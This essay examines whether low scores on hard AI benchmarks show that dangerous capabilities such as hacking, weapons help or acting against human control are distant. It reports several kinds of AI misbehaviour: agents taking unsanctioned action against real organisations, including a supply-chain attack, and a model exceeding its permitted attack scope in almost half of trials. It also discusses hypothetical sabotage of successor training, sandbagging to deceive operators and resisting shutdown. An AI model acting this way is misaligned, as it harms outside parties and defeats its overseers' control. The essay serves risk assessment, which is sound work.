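| Risk | Skills it needs | Does ARC-AGI test them? | Does Humanity's Last Exam test them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gathering information, finding weaknesses, building exploits | Partly, if the target is unfamiliar | Hardly |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Specialist knowledge, design, production, delivery | Hardly | Partly, but only general scientific knowledge |
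| Automated AI research | Programming, running experiments, choosing what to try | Partly, in forming and testing hypotheses | Partly, in mathematics and technical knowledge |
| Mass persuasion | Understanding people, adapting a message to them | No | No |
| Acting against human control | Planning, deception, adapting to people's responses | Partly, in adapting to new situations | Hardly |

A cyberattack takes at least two skills, as Epoch AI explains: finding a weakness in a program, and building an exploit that uses the weakness to crash the program or run the attacker's own code. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by the AI security company Irregular, points out that these skills vary with the target. Probing a web application without seeing its code is very different from attacking a workstation that runs known software.

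Probing an unfamiliar web application is a little like playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, because the attacker has to discover how it responds. Attacking known software depends more on having read a lot of code, which models have done. Humanity's Last Exam includes computer science, but one of its published questions is about the kinds of graph on which a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution. A model could get that question wrong and still notice a security flaw such as a program's failure to check the length of its input.

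For weapons, the answer depends on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, distinguishes two cases. In one, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new weapon, with the model replacing a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have.

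A low score on Humanity's Last Exam is more reassuring about the risk that a model helps develop a new weapon than about the risk that it helps a beginner build one. A model that fails specialist questions in biology and chemistry seems unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist, although the exam contains no questions about weapons and no practical work. A beginner needs knowledge that is much less specialized, along with help when a step goes wrong. A model could provide both while failing most of the exam.

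The exam also measured how confident models were in their answers, which may matter more to a beginner than the models' accuracy. At launch, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%, a measure of the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Beginners who follow confident but wrong instructions will probably fail, because they can't tell which steps are wrong. But models may be far more reliable on textbook material than on questions that the organisers selected because models got them wrong.

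Automated AI research needs programming, experiments and some judgement about which ideas to try. Humanity's Last Exam tests some of the necessary mathematics, and ARC-AGI tests the ability to form a hypothesis from little evidence. Neither requires a model to train another model or diagnose a failed training run. Anthropic's policy focuses on AI research partly because the field probably suits AI systems' current strengths. ARC Prize designs its tests around tasks that AI systems currently do badly, so models could become dangerously capable at AI research while still failing the newest puzzles.

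Of the skills that the main risks require, persuasion is the one these tests most clearly fail to measure. ARC-AGI tasks involve no conversation, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded open-ended questions and those that depended on subjective interpretation. A persuasive model has to work out what matters to a particular person and change its approach if the first one fails. Even a perfect score on both tests would be almost no evidence of whether a model could do this.

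### What triggers safeguards at AI companies

The leading companies define their danger thresholds by what a model could do, not by its score on either test. Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds. Two cover the known and new weapons described above, one covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one covers automated research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or persuasion. It also doesn't list the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail.

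OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce a model's risks before deployment if the model reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online summary, the main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. The summary adds that the framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail. The framework dates from April 2025, but this May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

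Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its own framework, which therefore now covers persuasion. The marketing firm Winsome Marketing, which reported on the change, also quotes new provisions for AI systems that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Here too, Google DeepMind describes an ability and a kind of behaviour instead of setting a benchmark score.

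When OpenAI judges how close a model is to a threshold, it mostly cites tests of the dangerous skill itself. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company pointed to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases its warning about the upcoming Astra model on internal coding and cybersecurity evaluations and expert opinion.

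Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to using a general measure of ability. A company can cross it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings two years' worth of ordinary progress. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI's overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

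Applying the threshold still takes a lot of judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this uncertain.

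METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. If evidence from inside the company is so hard to interpret, a score on a set of puzzles can hardly establish how much AI is speeding up research.

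### The case that every hard test measures danger indirectly

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that a test can be informative about dangerous tasks without containing any. People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well at arithmetic, even though the two have little in common. If a general ability similarly underlies AI models' performance across tasks, including dangerous ones, then a low score on any demanding test is evidence that a model is less dangerous.

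There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Models that are good at one thing therefore tend to be good at others.

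Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly similar, as one would expect if all the tests partly measured the same ability.

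The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this into a scale. It builds on the work of Ho and colleagues and uses the same S-shaped curve. Its units are arbitrary, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model at 140 should score about 25% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and a model at 150 about 72%.

The index also connects puzzle scores to more practical abilities. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points on it roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. A rise from 25% to 72% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles would then suggest that models could handle tasks about four times as long. Longer tasks matter for both cyberattacks and AI research, so rising scores on harmless puzzles could be a sign of growing danger,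 and a lack of progress could be reassuring.

Some people who work on AI risk also attribute dangerous abilities to general progress. The UK's AI Security Institute thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills were probably a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*.

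Senior scientists at the leading companies are even considering general measures to control the pace of development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that loss does not depend on the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

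This evidence makes it unreasonable to dismiss a low score just because the test contains no dangerous tasks. A model that did badly on a wide range of tests would probably be bad at hacking too.

### Why general ability doesn't rescue a low score

The sceptic's argument is weakest when scores are near zero, which is also when it relies most on them. Correlations depend on differences between scores, and the floor effect almost erases those differences. On Epoch AI's curve for the original ARC-AGI, a model at 110 on the index would score 0.06% and one at 130 would score 3.8%, although that 20-point gap in ability is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and o3's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 would not have counted towards those four.

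The correlations may also exaggerate how closely different abilities are linked. Newer models usually have more computing behind them and do better at almost everything, so any two tests that cover several years of models will tend to agree, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns about this and notes that benchmarks might disagree more among recent models alone. Even if the figure of 0.68 is right, a model's rank on a test in one category accounts for less than half of the variation in its rank on a test in another (0.68² = 0.46).

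Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores* post offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate, but companies work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

If there is a single underlying ability, a model that fails a hard test is probably limited in other ways too. If skills are separate, the failure may show only that companies haven't worked on that skill yet, while they have put enormous effort into programming. The post found a little evidence for separate skills. After accounting for general ability, it found a weaker second pattern that distinguished models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at mathematics and vision. Early Claude models were at the computer-task end and GPT-5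 was at the other, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. The post describes this as weak evidence, and skills could easily be partly shared and partly separate.

Hard tests are also unusual by design. ARC Prize looks for tasks that models do badly on despite their general ability, so its scores are probably a weaker guide to other skills than ordinary benchmark scores. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply while scores in biology and medicine rose only slightly, so the games would have greatly overstated models' progress in biology.

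A specialised model can be dangerous without scoring well in general. Epoch AI points out that such a model may score low on its main index despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which includes many tests that the main index leaves out. This suggests that general ability is not a good enough guide to hacking ability.

The most serious problem is that a common scale ranks models without showing where on the scale they become dangerous. This would be true even if every skill depended on one general ability. Suppose a model at 150 on the index takes a hard test with a difficulty of 165. If the test has the same steepness as ARC-AGI, the model will score about 4%. If a particular cyberattack has the same steepness and a difficulty of 145, the model would succeed about 74% of the time. If the attack's difficulty is 170, that falls to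 1.5%. These attack difficulties are invented, but the model would score 4% on the test in either case, so we can't use that score to work out how likely the attack is to succeed.

To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, evaluators have to test it on cyberattacks or on tasks that closely resemble them. Once they have those results, the hard test adds little information about that ability.

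People who care about general ability also have to count the tests that models pass. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher on the index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. A gap that size is enough to raise a score on the original ARC-AGI from about 4% to 72%. Between those two releases, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. If that score mattered because it reflected general ability, the index was a better guide, and it was rising quickly.

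### AI systems acting against human control

Failures on ARC-type tests are most relevant to the risk that an AI system will act against its operators. An attacker who uses AI can supply whatever the model lacks, for instance by interpreting an unexpected error message or choosing another target. An AI system working against its operators would usually have to manage alone, and it would also have to cope with their improvised attempts to stop it.

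ARC Prize argues that its games test this sort of independence. It wrote that ARC-AGI-3 "measures agent autonomy" in its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. Players have to explore an unfamiliar interface, recover from wrong assumptions and apply what they learn on one level to the next. ARC Prize expects AI agents to need the same abilities on unfamiliar websites and company software.

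The two models often failed because they mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing ideas from that game. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. A model that misunderstood an unfamiliar security system in this way might be detected before it learned how the system worked. A wrong move in the games only loses points, so this weakness may hinder a model trying to avoid detection more than it did in the games.

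Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a similar weakness in July. Epoch's EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether models can learn from experience, and the results suggested they had difficulty doing so. A system that can't learn from failed attempts would struggle to outmanoeuvre people who can.

Anthropic uses limits on what models can do as evidence of safety. According to its policy, the argument against catastrophic sabotage may at first rely heavily on such limits. A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. So it is reasonable in principle to treat an AI system's incompetence as protection against sabotage, as long as the system lacks a skill that sabotage would require.

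The sceptics' case is weaker for the kind of sabotage that Anthropic expects to be the main danger in the near term. In its scenario, an AI system already working inside a major AI company manipulates the training of its successors, or the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The system would be working with code, training data and test results, which it handles every day, so it would not need to make sense of an unfamiliar environment. The policy says that a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge could be enough if people rely on the system heavily and give it extensive access.

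The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test subterfuge, because the player has nobody to deceive, no monitor to avoid and no reason to hide a move. A model could fail every game and still be able to slip a subtle flaw into a program it understands well, or learn them all quickly and still be bad at lying. The risk report also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A system that was already working against its operators could score low on purpose to deceive them.

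Even where adaptability matters, a failure may not stay reassuring for long. The risk report acknowledges that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and the adaptability that ARC-AGI-3 measures did improve suddenly, within six months of the games' release. The failures in March 2026 were fair evidence that those models would have struggled to take control in an unfamiliar situation where people resisted them. They were much weaker evidence that a model couldn't sabotage the company that trained it, and little evidence of what models would be able to do by September.

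## Did dangerous capabilities wait until the hard tests were solved?

Models gained dangerous hacking abilities before they solved the hard tests. In April 2026, when no leading model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a new model could take over a simulated company network without help. No model took over a better-secured network until OpenAI had one that could also solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. There is much less evidence about biological weapons and loss of control.

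Some of the best-known cases are decisions to restrict a model or add safeguards. These are weaker evidence than test results, because a company can take precautions without knowing whether its model is dangerous.

### Precautions for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Filters blocked a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls made the model's weights harder to steal.

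ARC-AGI-2 scores were very low at the time. Chollet and colleagues listed none above 3% on 14 May, about a week before the release. Wizwand's *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)*, a web page of benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%. Its title refers to the public tasks, so this score may not be comparable with official scores on the hidden ones.

Anthropic never said that Opus 4, which failed the puzzles, was dangerous. When it applied the new protections, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them if a model reached a danger threshold, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below one. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. It applied them to Opus 4 partly to gain practice before they became necessary, and it said it might later remove them.

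So the case shows that Anthropic was uncertain about what Opus 4 could do, but it doesn't establish what the model could do. It is still a realistic example of the decision that low benchmark scores are supposed to inform. Anthropic had to choose a level of protection before it knew how much the model could help with weapons, and a score on coloured-grid puzzles would hardly have reduced that uncertainty.

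Later evidence about models of that period was fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and the result doesn't cover trained biologists or newer models. Still, for novices using mid-2025 models, low puzzle scores did coincide with a lack of demonstrated danger.

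### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

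The report doesn't name the Claude model the group used, so we can't match the campaign to a particular score. But Anthropic's best model had reached only 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by December, and Wizwand lists a score of 16% for Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July. Whichever Claude model the attackers used had almost certainly failed most of the puzzles.

A sceptic could point out that the attackers needed their considerable skill and funding. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that a 2025 model could have carried out such an operation alone, but much better evidence that a model can contribute to serious harm while failing a hard test.

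### Two models that could hack but not play

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Axios reported that the company had held the model back because of its hacking capabilities. A few US agencies had access, including the National Security Agency, but the government's civilian cybersecurity agency did not.

ARC Prize had released ARC-AGI-3 only 13 days earlier. ARC Prize lists no score for Mythos Preview, which might have done better than the models tested at launch.

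Holding a model back is a precaution too, but this model was also tested independently. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, it succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of those exercises before April 2025.

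Claude Opus 4.6 came second on the simulated company network, completing an average of 16 steps, or half of the attack. But the same model scored only 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder, even though members of the public can finish the games in that test.

GPT-5.5 is an even clearer case. ARC Prize scored it at 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview had. The institute also has a set of narrower hacking tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours each. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt under a tight computing limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the institute lifted the limit.

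A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

These results came after more than a year of measurable progress. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In early 2025, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were too low to show any trend, so anyone watching only those puzzles would have missed the rise in hacking ability.

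The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They were small and weakly defended, the models started with access to them, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. Models were not penalised for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, but the tests did establish that organisations with weak security had reason to worry. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

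The timing is also less striking than it seems, because ARC-AGI-3 was so new in April 2026 that almost any ability models already had would count as having come before the test was solved. By then, sceptics could point to scores near zero only on the newest test. Among older hard tests, the best system had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in December, and Mythos Preview itself scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

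### The network that held out

The best case for the sceptics is Zero Energy, the hardest network the institute has built. Its designers included many recommended defences and, unlike in earlier simulations, did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

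The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin puts the totals at 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Luck is unlikely to explain such a difference. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. Its successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

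Results on several other hacking tests rose sharply between the same two generations of models, and so did ARC-AGI-3 scores. The table combines the institute's findings with scores from ARC Prize, OpenAI and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
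| OpenAI's test on software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's "Hard" challenges on real systems | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's "Elite" challenges on real systems | None solved | None solved |

A prediction in July that a model scoring 7.8% on the games could not break into a well-secured network would have been right about Zero Energy. The September scores would also have been a useful warning, because the institute did not publish its results until December.

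Astra's results on the network simulations and on ARC-AGI-3 may have a common cause. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses and ran experiments on the network, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulations before. ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same skill, and ARC Prize observed Astra building compact models of how unfamiliar games worked. If attacking a well-secured network requires a model to work out an unfamiliar system by experiment, failing the games is evidence that it can't yet attack such a network. But Astra also improved at programming, operating a computer and mathematics, so both results could reflect general improvement. Comparing two models from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

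Comparing models from different companies weakens the link between ARC-AGI-3 scores and hacking ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times as high as Sol. But in OpenAI's comparison, Sol beat Opus 5 by 78.5% to 70% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Sol also led by 30.3% to 22.0% on the harder ExploitGym. Refusals by Opus 5 may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI ran its own models on these tests without their usual safeguards. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been a poor guide to which model was better at hacking.

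Humanity's Last Exam would have been no better a guide to dangerous capabilities. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on the exam and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, but Astra led on ExploitGym by 42.4% to 30.4%. OpenAI rated Astra, the model with the lower exam score, "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

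Large differences in puzzle scores may be more informative about hacking ability than small ones. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading US models on hacking. Kimi K3 also did worse on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where ARC Prize lists it at 60.4%, compared with 92.5% for Sol, which came out a week earlier.

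Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes three limits of the Zero Energy result: the institute switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't mean that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Sol's failure doesn't mean that it was harmless, either, since it solved about one in six of Irregular's Hard challenges, which use real software and hardware.

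### AI systems that exceeded their instructions

Evidence on loss of control is harder to compare with puzzle scores because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its later investigation concerned Mythos 5, which had pursued a supply-chain attack, a type of attack that reaches victims through software or services they trust. ARC Prize lists no score for Mythos 5 on any of its tests, so we can't tell from this incident whether the behaviour came before or after success on the games.

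Astra scored much higher than Sol on the games, but the evidence about their behaviour conflicts. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

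Sol's result is still a problem for anyone who takes comfort from low scores, because Sol failed most of the games yet exceeded its permission in almost half of OpenAI's trials. Weaker signs appeared earlier. In April 2026, the institute reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. None of these cases comes close to an AI system taking control from people who are trying to stop it, which is the risk to which ARC-type failures seemed most relevant.

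### The cases together

The table below counts a serious capability as demonstrated if a model completed an attack on a whole simulated network or did most of the work in real intrusions. It leaves out the loss-of-control cases, since they don't fit that definition.

| | Serious capability demonstrated | Serious capability not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard test mostly failed** | Espionage campaign of 2025 (Claude model unnamed, probably well below 50% on ARC-AGI-2); Claude Mythos Preview (no ARC-AGI-3 score, other leading models below 1%); GPT-5.5 (0.43% on ARC-AGI-3) | Claude Opus 4 (8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, safeguards a precaution); mid-2025 models in the biology trial; GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy (7.8% on ARC-AGI-3) |
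| **Hard test mostly solved** | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy (62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3); GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (100%) | GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges |

A model's place depends on how much ability counts as serious. GPT-5.5 is on the left because it completed the weakly defended network, and Sol is on the right because it failed against a much stronger one. Sol, the later model, could probably have completed the easier network too. Models became able to attack a poorly protected hospital or town council while they were still failing the games, but they became able to attack a company with good security at the same time as they reached high scores.

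These cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't independent. All the demonstrated capabilities belong to models from two companies. GPT-5.5, Sol and the two Astra models are successive products of one of them, and a single institute ran most of the network tests. The sample is also skewed, because people write reports about models that break into networks. Many weak models fail both the puzzles and the hacking tests and would fill the top right of the table, but few reports cover them. Models with low scores could therefore still be less likely to be dangerous on average.

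A few cases are still enough to reject the stronger claim that failing a hard test rules out serious hacking ability, since GPT-5.5 had that ability and failed the games. Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion less strongly because it never completed the network. These cases include no comparable counterexample for biological weapons. The two biology cases involve models from mid-2025. One was a precaution and the other was a trial that found no significant benefit, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

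Someone who waited for ARC-AGI-3 scores to rise before paying for better cyber defences would have started in July 2026 at the earliest, when Sol reached 7.8%, or in September, when Astra solved the games. That was three to five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap also held for Mythos Preview, the wait would have used up most of the time available to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

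## Which failures would be good evidence that danger is distant?

The most informative failures are at tasks that almost any dangerous system could do. GPT-5.5 failed the ARC-AGI-3 games but could still take over a weakly defended network, so its failure was a poor guide. There are five ways in which the best models could fail a test today even though dangerous AI is less than three years away:

- The harm doesn't require the model to do the task.
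- The task is harder than the harm.
- The model could have done the task, but it had poor tools or didn't try.
- The failure is peculiar to one model or one type of question.
- Models will learn to do the task within the three years.

A failure is good evidence only if all five are unlikely. Suppose that in futures where danger arrives within three years, each has an independent 5% chance of being true, and that models fail today if at least one is true. They would then fail in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of those futures. If they also fail in 90% of the other futures, a failure lowers a 30% probability of danger within three years to about 10%. If one of the five chances is 50% instead of 5%, the failure lowers it only to 22%.

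### Closing off the other explanations

A harm may require a task that a person can do instead of the model. AI research, for example, requires choosing which experiments to run, but a person can choose them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. A model with poor research judgement could therefore still speed up research a great deal.

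The task should also be easier than the harm. If a model can't take over a small, poorly defended network, it almost certainly can't take over a well-defended one. But a model that fails against a well-defended network may still succeed against a weaker one, so Sol's failure on Zero Energy didn't show that organisations with weak security were safe.

Testers can do a lot to give a model a fair chance. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety ran each company's models in the strongest software available for them, provided a powerful graphics processor where a project needed one, and set budgets high enough that few projects would run out of money. A low score under those conditions is more informative than one from a model given only a prompt. In tests of dangerous skills, testers also have to make sure that a model isn't scoring low because it refuses tasks it could do.

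A failure is better evidence that danger is distant if models from several companies share it, on many kinds of task, and it continues after their developers have had a few chances to fix it. Some failures persist for years but are too narrow to matter much. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of models that advise walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI suspects that such lapses matter little in practice, because a model working on a larger task is more likely to notice its mistake. Other failures are broad but don't last. On one test of keeping track of a very long text, no model had reached 40% until Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%.

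Whether the remaining gap is large depends on how fast models are closing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures for time horizons. Public models now have an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if a computer can check the answer, and this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose some harm required a year of skilled work, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the current horizon, or 6.2 doublings, which would take a little under two years at the recent pace.

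Such extrapolations are rough. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A pace measured on short tasks may therefore not carry over to long ones. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters less. ErnestScribbler's online post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that this uncertainty could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would move the date by only about four months.

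### How AI companies use failures as evidence

AI companies already treat some failures as evidence of safety, but they use tests designed around a specific harm. These failures can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest version is the inability argument, which holds that a system is acceptable because it can't do the harmful thing. This argument is appealing because it doesn't require trusting the model's intentions or the filters around it. The evidence comes from rule-out tests, where failing is good evidence that the model lacks an ability, even if passing wouldn't show that the model has it.

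In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for new weapons. Anthropic held that view "with some uncertainty" and released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before.

Anthropic relies on more than inability when it assesses the risk of sabotage by its own models. Only the first of the eight main claims in its August risk report is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Others concern what the models are inclined to do, and whether monitoring and other protections would limit the damage. Those claims could still hold if the models were more capable than Anthropic thought.

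In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work on scenarios about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no report from any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

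This is much better evidence about new weapons than a low score on Humanity's Last Exam. The exercise resembled the work Anthropic was worried about, included expert teams, and revealed a weakness that earlier models shared. It was less convincing about tools because the teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model. Their reports might have been better with a smoother set-up.

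Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to that score. He also expects someone to find a way around the models' characteristic weaknesses eventually, and he doubts this method would detect the resulting jump in capability in advance. A run of modest improvements can't rule out a jump with the next model. A better harness might even cause a jump in a model Anthropic had already released, since the company could only test it with the tools available at the time.

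A finding of "not yet" can still justify releasing a model, because Anthropic only needs to be right about that model while it is in use and can test the next one before release. A funder who wants to neglect urgent safety work for three years has to be right about every model released in that time. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, it would release about fourteen more versions in three years.

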